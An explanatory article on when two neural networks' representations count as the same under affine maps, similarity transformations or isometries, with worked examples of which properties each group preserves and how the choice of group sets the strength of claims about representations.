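# Affine, similarity and isometry equivalence of neural representations: what each group of transformations preserves

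## What does it mean for two networks to have the same representation?

Affine, similarity and isometry equivalence are three standards for deciding when two neural networks have the same internal representation. They differ in how much stretching, turning and shifting they allow between representations that count as the same.

A network computes its output in stages, and at each stage it turns the input into a list of d numbers. The list for one input at one place in the network is an *activation*, and the place is the *reading point*. In a language model, the reading point might be the residual stream (the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to) or a key vector inside an attention head. The *representation* at a reading point is the map from inputs to activations there. Researchers can't write out that map for every possible input, so they feed in n inputs and stack the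 n activations as the rows of an n-by-d matrix X. The literature on comparing networks has settled on using "representation" to refer to activations, as *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) points out, although some computer scientists would expect the word to mean the weights.

Suppose someone trains the same language model twice, changing only the random initial weights. Both copies predict text about equally well, but when given the same sentence, they produce activation vectors at the same layer that look unrelated. The distance between these vectors means little, because nothing in training ties coordinate 17 of the first copy to coordinate 17 of the second. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a matrix X, in which each column holds one neuron's responses, and a matrix Y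 made by reordering those columns. Both matrices contain the same neurons with the same responses, yet the entry-by-entry distance between them is almost never zero.

Undoing the shuffle is mostly not enough to match the neurons of two networks. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, took GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds and correlated every pair of neurons across models over 100 million tokens of text. Only 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they had counterparts in other models that consistently activated on the same inputs. Those few do seem to matter, since Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, disabled such neurons in five GPT-2 Small models and found significant effects on the models' predictions. The other 95–99% have no such counterparts. Either the models represent text in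 largely different ways, or they represent it in largely the same way but spread over different coordinates, and a neuron-by-neuron comparison cannot distinguish these two cases. Distinguishing them requires specifying which changes of coordinates do not count as a difference.

### Why the transformations must form a group

The natural move is to pick a set of transformations and call two representations the same if some member of the set carries one onto the other. Not every set will do. It has to be a *group*, which for transformations means three things:

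- the set contains the identity, the transformation that changes nothing;
- for every transformation in the set, the set also contains its inverse, the one that undoes it;
- applying one member of the set after another always gives a member of the set.

The general definition in *Geometric Algebra for Neural Networks* (2026) also asks for associativity, which transformations satisfy automatically.

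The identity transformation makes every representation the same as itself. Inverses ensure that if X is the same as Y, then Y is the same as X. Composition ensures that if X is the same as Y and Y is the same as Z, then X is the same as Z. A relation with these three properties is an *equivalence relation*.

If the allowed transformations do not form a group, "the same as" can fail to be symmetric or transitive. Suppose we allow only maps that shrink activations or preserve their size. This set contains the identity and is closed under composition, but it lacks inverses, so a large cloud of points would be "the same as" a small one while the small one was not the same as the large. Now suppose we allow only rotations of the plane by at most 10 degrees. Each has an inverse in the set, but eighteen 10-degree rotations turn every vector into its negative, which no single allowed rotation does.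 Asymmetry also occurs in real comparisons. Networks are often compared by using linear regression to predict one set of activations from the other and reporting the share of variance explained, and Williams and colleagues note that this score changes when the two networks swap roles. For example, if Y is X with half its columns set to zero, X predicts Y perfectly, but Y generally does not predict X perfectly.

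The *equivalence class* of a representation under a group is the set of all representations that the group's transformations can turn it into. For example, suppose three activations in the plane form a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5. Under isometries (rotations, reflections and shifts), their equivalence class is every 3-4-5 triangle, whatever its position or orientation, including mirror images.

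An *invariant* is a quantity with the same value for every member of the class, such as the triangle's area, 6. The triangle's leftmost coordinate is not an invariant because it differs between some members.

A calculation whose result changes when the activations are transformed can still be *equivariant*. This means that transforming the activations and then calculating gives the same result as calculating first and then transforming the result, so F(g·X) = g·F(X) for every transformation g in the group. The mean is equivariant, since rotating the triangle rotates its centre along with it. Taking the largest value in each coordinate is not equivariant under rotation. For the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), it gives (1, 1). If both points are first rotated by 45 degrees anticlockwise, it gives about (0.71, 0.71), but rotating the original result gives about (0, 1.41). The coordinatewise maximum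 therefore depends on the axes that the network happened to end up with.

The same formula appears in work on equivariant networks, where g acts on the network's input, for example by rotating a picture, and F is part of the network. Here g acts on the activations, and F is a calculation the analyst performs on them.

### Isometries, similarity transformations and affine maps

All three groups consist of maps of the form h' = Ah + t, where h is an activation, A is an invertible d-by-d matrix and t is a shift vector. The same A and t apply to every input. The groups differ only in the constraints on A.

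| Group | Condition on A | Equivalence class of a 3-4-5 triangle in the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Isometries | A = Q, where QᵀQ = I (a rotation or reflection) | every 3-4-5 triangle |
| Similarity transformations | A = sQ, with one scale factor s > 0 | every triangle with sides in the ratio 3:4:5 |
| Affine maps | any invertible A | every triangle with non-zero area |

Each of these sets of transformations is a group. Setting A = I and t = 0 gives the identity. Applying (A₁, t₁) and then (A₂, t₂) gives A₂A₁h + (A₂t₁ + t₂), which is also an affine map. The inverse is h = A⁻¹h' − A⁻¹t. If both matrices have the form sQ, their product is (s₂s₁)(Q₂Q₁), which is also a positive number times a rotation or reflection. If s₁ = s₂ = 1, the product also has scale factor 1.

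Every isometry is a similarity transformation, and every similarity transformation is an affine map, so each isometry class lies within a similarity class, and each similarity class lies within an affine class. Yu, Mineyev and Varshney (2018) prove in *A Group-Theoretic Approach to Computational Abstraction* that enlarging any group of transformations can merge classes but never split them. They illustrate this with polygons. Congruent polygons form one class under rotations and shifts, and adding rescaling merges the classes of all polygons with the same shape.

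An isometry in d dimensions has d(d−1)/2 + d free parameters, a similarity transformation has one more, and an affine map has d² + d. For d = 768, the counts are 295,296, 295,297 and 590,592. Similarity equivalence therefore ignores only differences in overall scale beyond what isometry equivalence ignores, while affine equivalence also ignores hundreds of thousands of independent stretches and shears.

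Reordering neurons is an isometry, since a permutation matrix satisfies QᵀQ = I. The representations with shuffled columns in the example of Williams and colleagues are therefore equivalent under all three groups. Ignoring isometries is not always desirable, however. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) gives the case of word embeddings built so that each axis has a fixed meaning, such as a scale from "dark" to "bright". Rotating such an embedding destroys those meanings, and a comparison that ignores rotations would not detect the loss.

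All three groups, as defined here, include shifts and reflections, but definitions vary in the literature, so a group's name doesn't always tell you which transformations it includes. Classical shape analysis often permits rotations but not mirror images. Many papers on neural networks write only the matrix part, A, and refer to invariance to "orthogonal transformations". These papers have usually already removed the shift t by *centring*, which means subtracting the mean activation h̄ from every row of X. Since the mean itself moves to Ah̄ + t, the centred activation h − h̄ becomes A(h − h̄), which doesn't contain t. "The same up to an orthogonal transformation" and "the same up to an isometry" are therefore equivalent claims on centred data, but not on raw data.

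The matrix X is also only a sample of the representation. If some A and t map one network's n activations onto another's, the two representations are equivalent on those n inputs, but the same A and t may fail on other inputs. *On Affine Homotopy between Language Encoders* starts from this problem and studies the relation between encoders as functions, whereas most earlier work looked for a matrix that fits on a finite set of strings.

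### From Klein's geometry to neural activations

The underlying idea goes back at least to 1872, when the mathematician Felix Klein, in *A comparative review of recent researches in geometry* (English text reissued in 2008), proposed to define a geometry by its group of transformations. Ordinary geometric properties do not depend on where a figure lies, how large it is, or whether one looks at it or its mirror image. Klein called the transformations that change only those things the principal group, and in three dimensions they are exactly the similarity transformations. He then defined geometric properties as those the principal group leaves unchanged. Replacing the principal group with another group gives another geometry, with its own meaningful properties.

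Two details of his text apply to neural representations. He first required only that a group be closed under composition, and added in a later footnote that it must contain inverses. Closure under composition does not guarantee inverses when there are infinitely many transformations, as the shrinking maps above show. He also worked out that the properties a larger group destroys reappear as relations between the figure and some extra object that is held fixed. Under affine maps, an angle between activations is therefore a property of the representation together with a chosen inner product, not of the representation alone.

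S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, applied the same reasoning to single numbers. A British Association committee had failed for seven years to agree on whether anyone can measure a sensation such as loudness. Stevens classified scales by the transformations that produce an equally good scale, and accepted a statistic only if it stays valid under those transformations. Temperature in Celsius is an *interval scale*, which allows x' = ax + b, as in the conversion to Fahrenheit. This conversion changes ratios, since 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, but it keeps equal differences equal, so the steps from 10 to 20 and from 20 to 30 degrees Celsius also match in Fahrenheit. Length in metres is a *ratio scale*, which allows only x' = ax, so a length that is twice another in metres is also twice as long in feet.

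Interval scales are the one-dimensional counterpart of the groups above, except that the factor a must be positive (Narens, 1981), which rules out reflections. The most important distinction, between affine maps and similarity transformations, disappears in one dimension because an invertible matrix is then just a non-zero number, that is, a positive scale times plus or minus one. The two differ only in two or more dimensions, where an affine map can stretch one direction and not another. Stevens uses "similarity group" in a narrower sense than we do here, for x' = ax with no shift.

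Philosophers of mind brought this question to neural networks. Paul Churchland had suggested that two concepts are similar insofar as they lie close together in a network's activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore replied in 1992 that this works only within one space. They asked what would make two networks' spaces the same, since the networks may have different weights and even different numbers of units. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that the pattern of distances between points must match, even if the axes don't.

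Their procedure takes m inputs, computes the Euclidean distance between every pair of activations in each network, and correlates the two lists of m(m−1)/2 distances. Using distances removes shifts, rotations and reflections. Correlating them removes overall scale. In present terms, the score is invariant under similarity transformations. (A perfect score does not quite prove equivalence, since correlation also ignores a constant added to every distance.)

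They tested the comparison on small networks with three hidden units that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. For each of four ways of encoding the input, they trained five networks from different random weights. Within an encoding, the distances correlated above 0.87 for every pair of networks. Across three of the encodings, they correlated above 0.8. This answers Fodor and Lepore by showing that the comparison is possible, but it is weak evidence about networks in general. Three hidden units that must separate five colours have little freedom to arrange them differently, and the inputs in those three encodings were already correlated at about 0.6 or higher.

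Neuroscientists faced the same problem when testing computational models against brain recordings, because they had to know which unit of the model corresponded to which recorded cell or patch of tissue. *Representational Similarity Analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) addresses this problem with a method of the same name. This method, too, compares tables of dissimilarities between inputs, without matching units.

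In this work the group was a by-product of the formula. It became an explicit choice when Williams and colleagues defined a family of distances between networks. To use one, you choose a group, find the transformation in it that best aligns the two representations, and measure the difference that remains. Klabunde and colleagues then catalogued six groups in use and said that a similarity measure should ignore exactly the transformations under which representations count as equivalent. They also report that researchers still disagree about which transformations these are. Raghu and colleagues had argued for all invertible linear maps, because a following linear layer can undo any of them. Kornblith and colleagues objected that such maps can affect training, and preferred orthogonal ones.

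*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, September 2026) sets out the three nested groups explicitly. It addresses the popular hypothesis that networks represent concepts linearly, for instance as directions in activation space. Klabunde and colleagues already had all the components of its formulas, but Yao and colleagues make the choice of group part of the hypothesis, whereas Williams and colleagues treat it as part of how similarity is measured. On their view, two researchers who assume different groups are testing different hypotheses even if they compute the same number.

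Some changes to a trained network's weights alter its activations without changing any of its outputs. Yao and colleagues argue that any group used for a claim about the model has to include the resulting changes of coordinates. They therefore disagree with Klein that the choice of group is "quite arbitrary", although it is in abstract geometry.

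## What do affine maps, similarity transformations and isometries each preserve?

Once a group is chosen, only its invariants can count as facts about the representation. Four points in the plane are enough to show how the three groups differ. Let A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0), C = (0, 3) and M = (2, 0) be the activations of four inputs in a layer with two units. A, B and C form a 3-4-5 triangle with its right angle at A, and M is the midpoint of AB.

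The isometry in this example rotates the plane a quarter turn anticlockwise and then shifts it by (1, 1), so (x, y) becomes (1 − y, 1 + x). The similarity transformation doubles both coordinates. The affine map is a shear that sends (x, y) to (x + y, y).

| | Original | Quarter turn and shift | Doubling | Shear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | (4, 0) | (1, 5) | (8, 0) | (4, 0) |
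| C | (0, 3) | (−2, 1) | (0, 6) | (3, 3) |
| M | (2, 0) | (1, 3) | (4, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Distances AB, AC, BC | 4, 3, 5 | 4, 3, 5 | 8, 6, 10 | 4, 4.24, 3.16 |
| Angle at A | 90° | 90° | 90° | 45° |
| Is M the midpoint of AB? | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Which of A and B is nearer to C? | A | A | A | B |

The quarter turn keeps every distance. Doubling changes the distances but keeps their ratios and the right angle. The shear keeps M halfway between A and B but halves the angle at A. It also makes AC longer than AB, when it used to be shorter, and changes C's nearest neighbour from A to B. (After the shear, M is exactly as far from C as B is, so the last row compares only the two vertices.)

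### The table of invariants

In the next table, u and v are *displacements*, meaning differences between two activations. The shift cancels in a difference, so h₂ − h₁ becomes A(h₂ − h₁), and most of the rows follow from that. In formulas, A is always the matrix of the map, not the point.

| Property | Affine maps | Similarity transformations | Isometries | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collinearity | yes | yes | yes | the point p + r(q − p) goes to p′ + r(q′ − p′) |
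| Midpoints and ratios along a line | yes | yes | yes | r stays the same in that formula |
| Parallelism | yes | yes | yes | if v = cu, then Av = cAu |
| Dimension of a subspace | yes | yes | yes | an invertible A sends independent vectors to independent vectors |
| Linear separability | yes | yes | yes | a separating hyperplane goes to a hyperplane with the same inputs on each side |
| Ratios of volumes | yes | yes | yes | A multiplies every volume by the absolute value of its determinant |
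| Angles between displacements, including right angles | no | yes | yes | sQu · sQv = s²(u · v), and s² cancels against the lengths |
| Ratios of distances | no | yes | yes | every distance grows by the same factor s |
| Nearest neighbours | no | yes | yes | a common factor cannot change which distance is smallest |
| Shares of variance along the principal directions | no | yes | yes | the covariance matrix Σ becomes s²QΣQᵀ |
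| Distances and absolute scale | no | no | yes | Qv is as long as v |

Affine maps preserve comparisons of length only between segments on the same line or on parallel lines. Every affine map therefore keeps AM and MB equally long. AC starts out shorter than AB, but the shear makes it longer.

Linear separability is the property that matters most for *linear probes*, which are linear classifiers trained on activations to test whether they encode some property, such as the tense of a sentence. If some hyperplane separates past-tense from present-tense inputs, some hyperplane will still separate them after any affine map. The width of the gap between the two classes is a distance, so only isometries preserve it. Many researchers penalize the length of the probe's weight vector during training, and Yao and colleagues point out that the fitted probe then transforms consistently only under isometries.

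Small changes in how a quantity is computed can change which transformations preserve it. One example is the number of dimensions a set of activations occupies. The exact rank of the centred matrix is an affine invariant, but noise usually makes the rank full. People therefore run a principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, and count the directions whose variance exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1% of the largest variance, similarity transformations preserve the count. If it is a fixed variance of 0.01, only isometries do, since doubling the activations quadruples every variance.

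### A shift changes the norms of raw activations and the cosines between them

The table includes angles between displacements but not cosines between activations, and the two are easy to confuse. Yao and colleagues say that similarity transformations preserve cosine similarity and that isometries preserve norms. Neither claim holds for raw activations, because they include shifts in both groups, and shifts can change norms and cosines.

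An isometry preserves the distances between activations, but if it includes a shift, it can change their norms and cosines. The norm of an activation is its distance from the origin, and the cosine between two activations, h₁ · h₂ / (‖h₁‖‖h₂‖), depends on the angle between them as seen from the origin. A shift moves the activations but not the origin. In the example, B and C are at right angles as seen from the origin, so their cosine is 0. The quarter turn and shift move them to (1, 5) and (−2, 1), which changes their cosine to 3/√130, or about 0.26, and their norms from 4 and 3 to about 5.10 and 2.24. All distances between the four points stay the same.

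Adding a larger shift, (100, 100), to the original points raises the cosine between B and C to more than 0.999. A large enough shift can make any set of activations almost parallel.

Norms and cosines are safe in three situations:

- The vectors are displacements. The cosine between the displacements AB and AC is 0 before and after the quarter turn and shift.
- The data are centred, which removes the shift. Yao and colleagues themselves mention this remedy later on.
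- The maps have no shift. Rotations and reflections about the origin keep both norms and cosines, and adding a scale factor costs only the norms.

Klabunde and colleagues avoid the slip by listing shifts separately and crediting them only with keeping distances.

However, centring replaces the origin with the sample mean, so the cosine between two centred activations depends on which other inputs are in the sample. When the sample is A, B and C, the centred cosine between B and C is about −0.81. Adding M to the sample moves the mean and changes the cosine to about −0.77. Every isometry preserves the centred cosine as long as the sample contains the same inputs.

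### Points, displacements and readout directions

Software stores an activation, a displacement and the weights of a probe in the same format, as a list of d numbers. They respond differently to a change of coordinates:

- an activation is a point, and h′ = Ah + t;
- a displacement loses the shift, so v′ = Av;
- a *readout direction*, the weight vector w of a linear probe, becomes w′ = A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed.

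The third law follows from requiring the new probe to give every input the same score as the old one. The old score is w · h + b, where b is a constant called the bias. The new score is w′ · (Ah + t) + b′. The two agree for every h exactly when Aᵀw′ = w and b′ = b − w′ · t. The change in bias cancels the w′ · t that the shift adds to the score, so a probe without a bias term generally has no exact counterpart after a shift.

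Before the shear, the readout direction (1, 0) gives each point its first coordinate as a score. The shear changes the first coordinate to x + y, so recovering x means subtracting the second coordinate, and the readout direction becomes (1, −1). The displacement from A to B stays at (4, 0). The cosine between the readout direction and the displacement therefore falls from 1 to 1/√2, or about 0.71.

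But their inner product is 4 both times. Every affine map preserves this product, because w′ · v′ = wᵀA⁻¹Av = w · v. Adding v to an activation raises the probe's score by this amount.

Researchers who find a direction with a probe often want to add that direction to the activations, so a rule f that converts readout directions into displacements would be useful. To be consistent, f should be equivariant: f(A⁻ᵀw) = Af(w). Yao and colleagues prove that in two or more dimensions, the only rule that is equivariant under every invertible A sends every readout direction to zero.

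Their proof uses the maps that leave a readout direction unchanged. In the plane, take w = (1, 0) and let the displacement f(w) be (p, q). The shear that sends (x, y) to (x, x + y) does not change x, so it does not change w, and consistency requires that it not change (p, q) either. But it sends (p, q) to (p, p + q), so p = 0. The map that sends (x, y) to (x, 2y) also leaves w unchanged, and it sends (0, q) to (0, 2q), so q = 0 and the displacement is zero. Intuitively, a readout direction fixes a family of parallel hyperplanes, on each of which the score is constant, but without a notion of right angle there is no preferred way to cross from one hyperplane to the next.

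The exception is one dimension, where a map multiplies displacements by a number a and divides readouts by a, so f(w) = 1/w is consistent.

An inner product defines the right angles that affine structure lacks. If A is a rotation or reflection Q, then A⁻ᵀ = Q as well, so readouts and displacements transform the same way and the rule f(w) = w is consistent. If A = sQ, displacements are multiplied by s and readouts are divided by s. For example, with s = 2 and no rotation or reflection, the displacement (4, 0) becomes (8, 0) and the readout (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0). The rule f(w) = w then gives the correct direction but the wrong length, so Yao and colleagues allow it under similarity transformations only for directions.

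An alternative to copying w is the rule f(w) = w/‖w‖², which gives the shortest displacement that raises the score by 1. This rule is consistent under similarity transformations in both length and direction. In the doubling example, it gives (1, 0) before the doubling and (2, 0) after. In one dimension, it reduces to the exception above.

The impossibility result also covers only rules whose sole input is w. A rule that uses the data as well can be consistent under all affine maps. One example is f(w) = Σw, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. An affine map with linear part A changes Σ to AΣAᵀ and w to A⁻ᵀw, so Σw becomes AΣAᵀA⁻ᵀw = AΣw, which is how a displacement transforms. The result depends on the inputs used to compute Σ, much as a centred cosine depends on the sample.

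### Maps that preserve lines, angles or distances

The results so far describe what a map of the form Ah + t preserves. Their converses show that a map which preserves certain structure must have this form. This is useful because the definition of a representation doesn't guarantee that the map from one network's activations to another's is linear.

The *fundamental theorem of affine geometry* concerns maps that preserve straight lines. *The Fundamental Theorems of Affine and Projective Geometry Revisited* (Artstein-Avidan and Slomka, 2016) traces its earliest form to 1847. In its classical version, any one-to-one map of d-dimensional space onto itself that takes every three collinear points to collinear points is affine, provided d is at least 2. The theorem does not assume that the map is continuous. It fails in one dimension because all points are collinear, so even a non-affine map such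 as x³ satisfies the condition.

Artstein-Avidan and Slomka show that a continuous map in three dimensions must be affine if it keeps all lines in five directions straight, provided no three of those directions lie in a plane. They also construct a curved polynomial map that keeps all lines in four such directions straight, so four directions are not enough.

However, the theorem applies only to maps defined on the whole space. On a convex region, *fractional linear* maps, which divide Ah + t by another linear expression in h, can keep every segment straight without being affine. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x/(1 + x), y/(1 + x)), defined where x and y are not negative, sends A to (0, 0), M to (2/3, 0) and B to (4/5, 0). The image of M is still on the line through the images of A and B, but it is no longer their midpoint. Activations often fill only part of the space. After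 a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, no coordinate is negative. In such cases, one has to check that a map preserves midpoints as well as straight segments to establish that it is affine.

The lecture notes *Hyperbolic geometry* (2020) include the result that a linear map preserves angles exactly when it is a similarity, and *Angle Preserving Mappings* (2015) proves that preserving right angles is enough. If e₁ and e₂ are perpendicular unit vectors, then e₁ + e₂ and e₁ − e₂ are also perpendicular. If a linear map A preserves right angles, the inner product of A(e₁ + e₂) and A(e₁ − e₂) is therefore zero. That product equals ‖Ae₁‖² − ‖Ae₂‖², so A stretches e₁ and e₂ by the same factor s. The same holds for every pair of vectors in an orthonormal basis, so A maps the basis to perpendicular vectors of length s, which makes A equal to s times a rotation or reflection.

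A nonlinear map can preserve the angles between raw activations without being a similarity transformation. For example, multiplying each h by its own squared norm keeps the direction of every activation, and therefore every cosine between raw activations, but *Angle Preserving Mappings* notes that this map is not a similarity transformation. It sends M to (8, 0) and B to (64, 0), so M is no longer the midpoint. Equal cosines between raw activations are therefore weak evidence that two representations have the same shape.

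Preserving angles between displacements restricts a map much more. The geometry textbook *Euclidean plane and its relatives* (2013) has an exercise to prove that a one-to-one map of the plane onto itself multiplies all distances by one constant if it preserves the angles of every triangle. Each triangle keeps its angles, so its sides all scale by the same factor. Two triangles with a common side must share that factor, and a chain of such triangles connects any two segments.

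A weaker condition is that a map preserves the angles at which curves cross. According to the theorem in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021), the only maps that do this in three or more dimensions are similarity transformations and their combinations with an inversion. An inversion sends h to h/‖h‖², which moves points near the origin far away from it.

A map that preserves all distances also preserves all inner products between displacements from a common point, because u · v = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − ‖u − v‖²)/2 for any two such displacements u and v. The map must therefore be a rotation or reflection plus a shift.

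*Definable coordinate geometries over fields, part 2* (2025) proves that the affine maps that keep equal lengths equal are exactly the similarity transformations, so the numerical values of the distances are not needed to identify them. Heitzig's *A Characterization of Similarity Maps Between Euclidean Spaces* proves the same for continuous maps on spaces of two or more dimensions, even when the second space has a different dimension from the first. This covers continuous maps that never change the order of two distances, because they also keep equal distances equal. If nearest-neighbour comparisons of this kind held across the whole space, they would therefore determine the representation up to a similarity transformation, but on a finite sample they do not fully determine it.

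### Testing for equivalence on a finite sample

The converse theorems are of little direct use with data, since a few thousand activations in 768 dimensions will almost never include three on a line. The practical question is whether some map in the group carries the rows of X onto the rows of Y. Suppose that both are centred n-by-d matrices with d independent columns. After centring only the matrix part of the map remains, and Y = XAᵀ. There is an exact test for each group:

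- *Affine maps:* X and Y have the same column space, meaning that every column of Y is a combination of the columns of X and vice versa.
- *Similarity transformations:* YYᵀ = s²XXᵀ for some positive s.
- *Isometries:* YYᵀ = XXᵀ.

The n × n matrix XXᵀ is the *Gram matrix*. Its entry in row i and column j is the inner product between the centred activations of inputs i and j.

If the columns of Y are combinations of the columns of X, the coefficients form the matrix Aᵀ, and A is invertible because both matrices have d independent columns. This proves the affine test. For the isometry test, if Y = XQᵀ then YYᵀ = XQᵀQXᵀ = XXᵀ. Conversely, equal Gram matrices imply equal column spaces, so Y = XAᵀ and XAᵀAXᵀ = XXᵀ. Since the columns of X are independent, we can cancel X on the left and Xᵀ on the right, which leaves AᵀA = I. The same argument with a factor of s² proves the test for similarity transformations.

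The four points satisfy one relation, A + B − 2M = 0. A second set of four points, not all on one line, has the same column space exactly when it satisfies the same relation, which means that the new M is the midpoint of the new A and B. In general, the affine test checks whether the two sets of activations satisfy all the same relations of this form, with coefficients that add up to zero.

The sheared points pass the affine test but fail the similarity and isometry tests. The diagonal entries of the Gram matrix are the squared distances of the points from their mean. The shear raises the entry for A from 2.81 to 5.63 and lowers the entry for B from 6.81 to 3.63, so no single factor s² can account for both changes. Doubling multiplies every entry by 4, so the doubled points pass the similarity test. The quarter turn and shift leaves every entry unchanged.

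Without M, any two triangles would pass the affine test, because three points in the plane satisfy no relation of this kind unless they lie on a line. The same happens in d dimensions with d + 1 inputs.

The Gram matrix and the table of distances between inputs contain the same information. If K is the Gram matrix, the squared distance between activations i and j is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. For A and B this gives 2.8125 + 6.8125 + 6.375 = 16, or 4². Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, relate both to the *Procrustes distance*, which is the difference that remains between X and Y after centring the data and applying the best rotation or reflection. (Their printed formula for the squared distance between activations has the square of Kᵢⱼ in place of 2Kᵢⱼ.) The Procrustes distance is zero exactly when the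 two tables of distances match. Harvey and colleagues also prove that it equals the Bures distance between the two Gram matrices, and that a scale-free version of the Procrustes distance has a counterpart of the same kind. Fitting a rotation and comparing Gram matrices therefore test the same thing, but comparing Gram matrices also works when the networks have different widths, since both matrices are n-by-n.

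*Whitening* puts the affine test in the same form. It multiplies the centred activations by Σ^(−1/2) so that their covariance matrix becomes the identity. The Gram matrix of the whitened data is n times X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ, the matrix that projects onto the column space of X. Two column spaces are equal exactly when their projection matrices are equal, so two representations are affinely equivalent on the sample exactly when their whitened versions are isometric.

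None of these equations will hold exactly for real networks, and most common similarity measures quantify how closely one of them holds.

### How far an affine map can bend an angle

An affine map whose linear part A is close to a rotation should change angles only slightly, and the *condition number* k quantifies this. It is the largest singular value of A divided by the smallest, which is the greatest factor by which A stretches any direction divided by the least. It equals 1 exactly when A is a multiple of a rotation or reflection.

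A map that stretches the first coordinate by k and leaves the second unchanged sends the perpendicular vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) to (k, 1) and (k, −1). The cosine of the angle between them is then (k² − 1)/(k² + 1), which is 0.6 at k = 2 and 0.98 at k = 10, where the vectors are almost parallel.

No map with condition number k can do worse to perpendicular vectors. Lin and Sinnamon (2012), in *The Generalized Wielandt Inequality in Inner Product Spaces*, prove a bound for all starting angles. If φ is the angle before the map and ψ the angle after it, then

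tan(φ/2)/k ≤ tan(ψ/2) ≤ k·tan(φ/2).

For example, a 60-degree angle can become anything from about 32 to 98 degrees at k = 2. Two displacements with a cosine of 0.9 can fall to 0.65 at k = 2 and to −0.68 at k = 10, so even a high cosine can change sign. When k is close to 1, a second bound from Lin and Sinnamon is more useful. It shows that no cosine can change by more than 2(k − 1)/(k + 1), which is less than 0.1 at k = 1.1.

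The shear in the four-point example has k ≈ 2.62, so the cosine between two vectors that were perpendicular can rise from 0 to at most 0.745. For AB and AC it rises to 0.707. Perpendicular vectors reach the maximum only if they lie symmetrically about the directions of greatest and least stretch, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do above.

A map can change the ratio of two distances by a factor of at most k, so it preserves the order of two neighbours if one is more than k times as far away as the other. C was 3 from A and 5 from B, a ratio of 1.67. This is less than the shear's k of 2.62, so the shear was able to reverse their order. In high-dimensional data, the nearest and second-nearest neighbours are often almost equally far away, so very little stretching can swap them.

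These are worst cases, and average distortion can be much smaller. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured the distortion in a small image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. He multiplied the activations before the last layer by matrices of increasing condition number k, and adjusted the last layer so that the predictions stayed the same. At k = 20, perpendicular vectors could in principle reach a cosine of 0.995. The average change in cosine was about 0.08, but about 37% of activations had a different nearest neighbour by cosine.

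In a second network, trained on images of digits, about 16% of the ten nearest neighbours changed, not the 28% that Cain reports. He measured an overlap of 0.72 by dividing the number of shared neighbours by the number that appear in either list. With ten neighbours in each list, that overlap means about 8.4 are shared.

The digits network gives some idea of the condition numbers that ordinary analysis choices involve. The eigenvalues of its covariance matrix run from about 0.015 to 36.6. Whitening divides the activations along each principal direction by the square root of that direction's eigenvalue, so the whitening map has a condition number of about 49. Whitening the activations before computing cosines therefore distorts the coordinates more than the strongest distortion quoted above. Cain constructed and inserted the k = 20 maps himself, so his results measure the effect of a given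 amount of stretching, not how much stretching separates two independently trained networks.

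## How does the choice of group set the strength of a claim?

Allowing a larger group of transformations weakens the claim that two representations are the same. But the claim that a representation has some property rests on fewer assumptions if a larger group preserves that property. The two effects are easy to confuse because "up to affine maps" can appear in both kinds of claim.

An *equivalence claim* has the form "X and Y are the same up to G". The claim is stronger when G is smaller, because a smaller group contains fewer transformations that could turn X into Y. Mardia and Patrangenaru (2005), in *Directions and projective shapes*, give the example of a square and a non-square rectangle, which are the same up to affine maps but not up to similarity transformations.

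A *property claim* has the form "this representation has property P". The claim that some hyperplane separates past-tense from present-tense inputs stays true under every affine map, so it requires no assumption about angles or lengths. The claim that the tense direction is perpendicular to the plural direction stays true under similarity transformations, but a shear can make it false, so it depends on a choice of inner product. The drawback of a large group is that it preserves few properties.

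If X and Y are equivalent under G, then every property invariant under G holds for both or for neither. Suppose a researcher finds that the tense and plural directions are perpendicular in one language model, and that an affine map carries its activations exactly onto those of a second model. The corresponding directions in the second model may not be perpendicular, because affine maps don't always preserve right angles. If the researcher also showed that the map is a similarity transformation, it would follow that they are perpendicular.

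A similarity score becomes less demanding when it is invariant under more transformations. *Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) finds linear combinations of one network's neurons that correlate as strongly as possible with linear combinations of the other's, and its result doesn't change under any invertible affine map of either network's representation. Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, called this invariance "especially apt" for neural networks, for much the same reasons that Raghu and colleagues gave for ignoring invertible linear maps. Ignoring affine differences may be reasonable, but it makes a high CCA score weaker evidence that two networks are alike, because more pairs of representations can reach it.

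### Counting the invariants that each group leaves

We can measure the strength of an equivalence claim by counting the independent conditions it imposes. On n inputs, activations of width d contain nd numbers. A group with k free parameters can account for k of them, which leaves nd − k independent invariants. Two equivalent representations must agree on all of these. Mardia and Patrangenaru state this rule on the condition that only the identity leaves every point fixed. This condition holds for all three groups if the activations do not all lie in one hyperplane.

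The four points of the earlier example, A = (0, 0), B = (4, 0), C = (0, 3) and M = (2, 0), contain eight numbers. To find their invariants, one can use *registration*, which moves a few points to standard positions and reads off the coordinates of the others:

- An affine map can send A, B and C to (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). M then lands on (0.5, 0), which gives 8 − 6 = 2 invariants.
- A similarity transformation can standardize only two points. With A at (0, 0) and B at (1, 0), C lands on (0, 0.75) and M on (0.5, 0), which gives 8 − 4 = 4 invariants. (A reflection can turn 0.75 into −0.75, so the sign does not count.)
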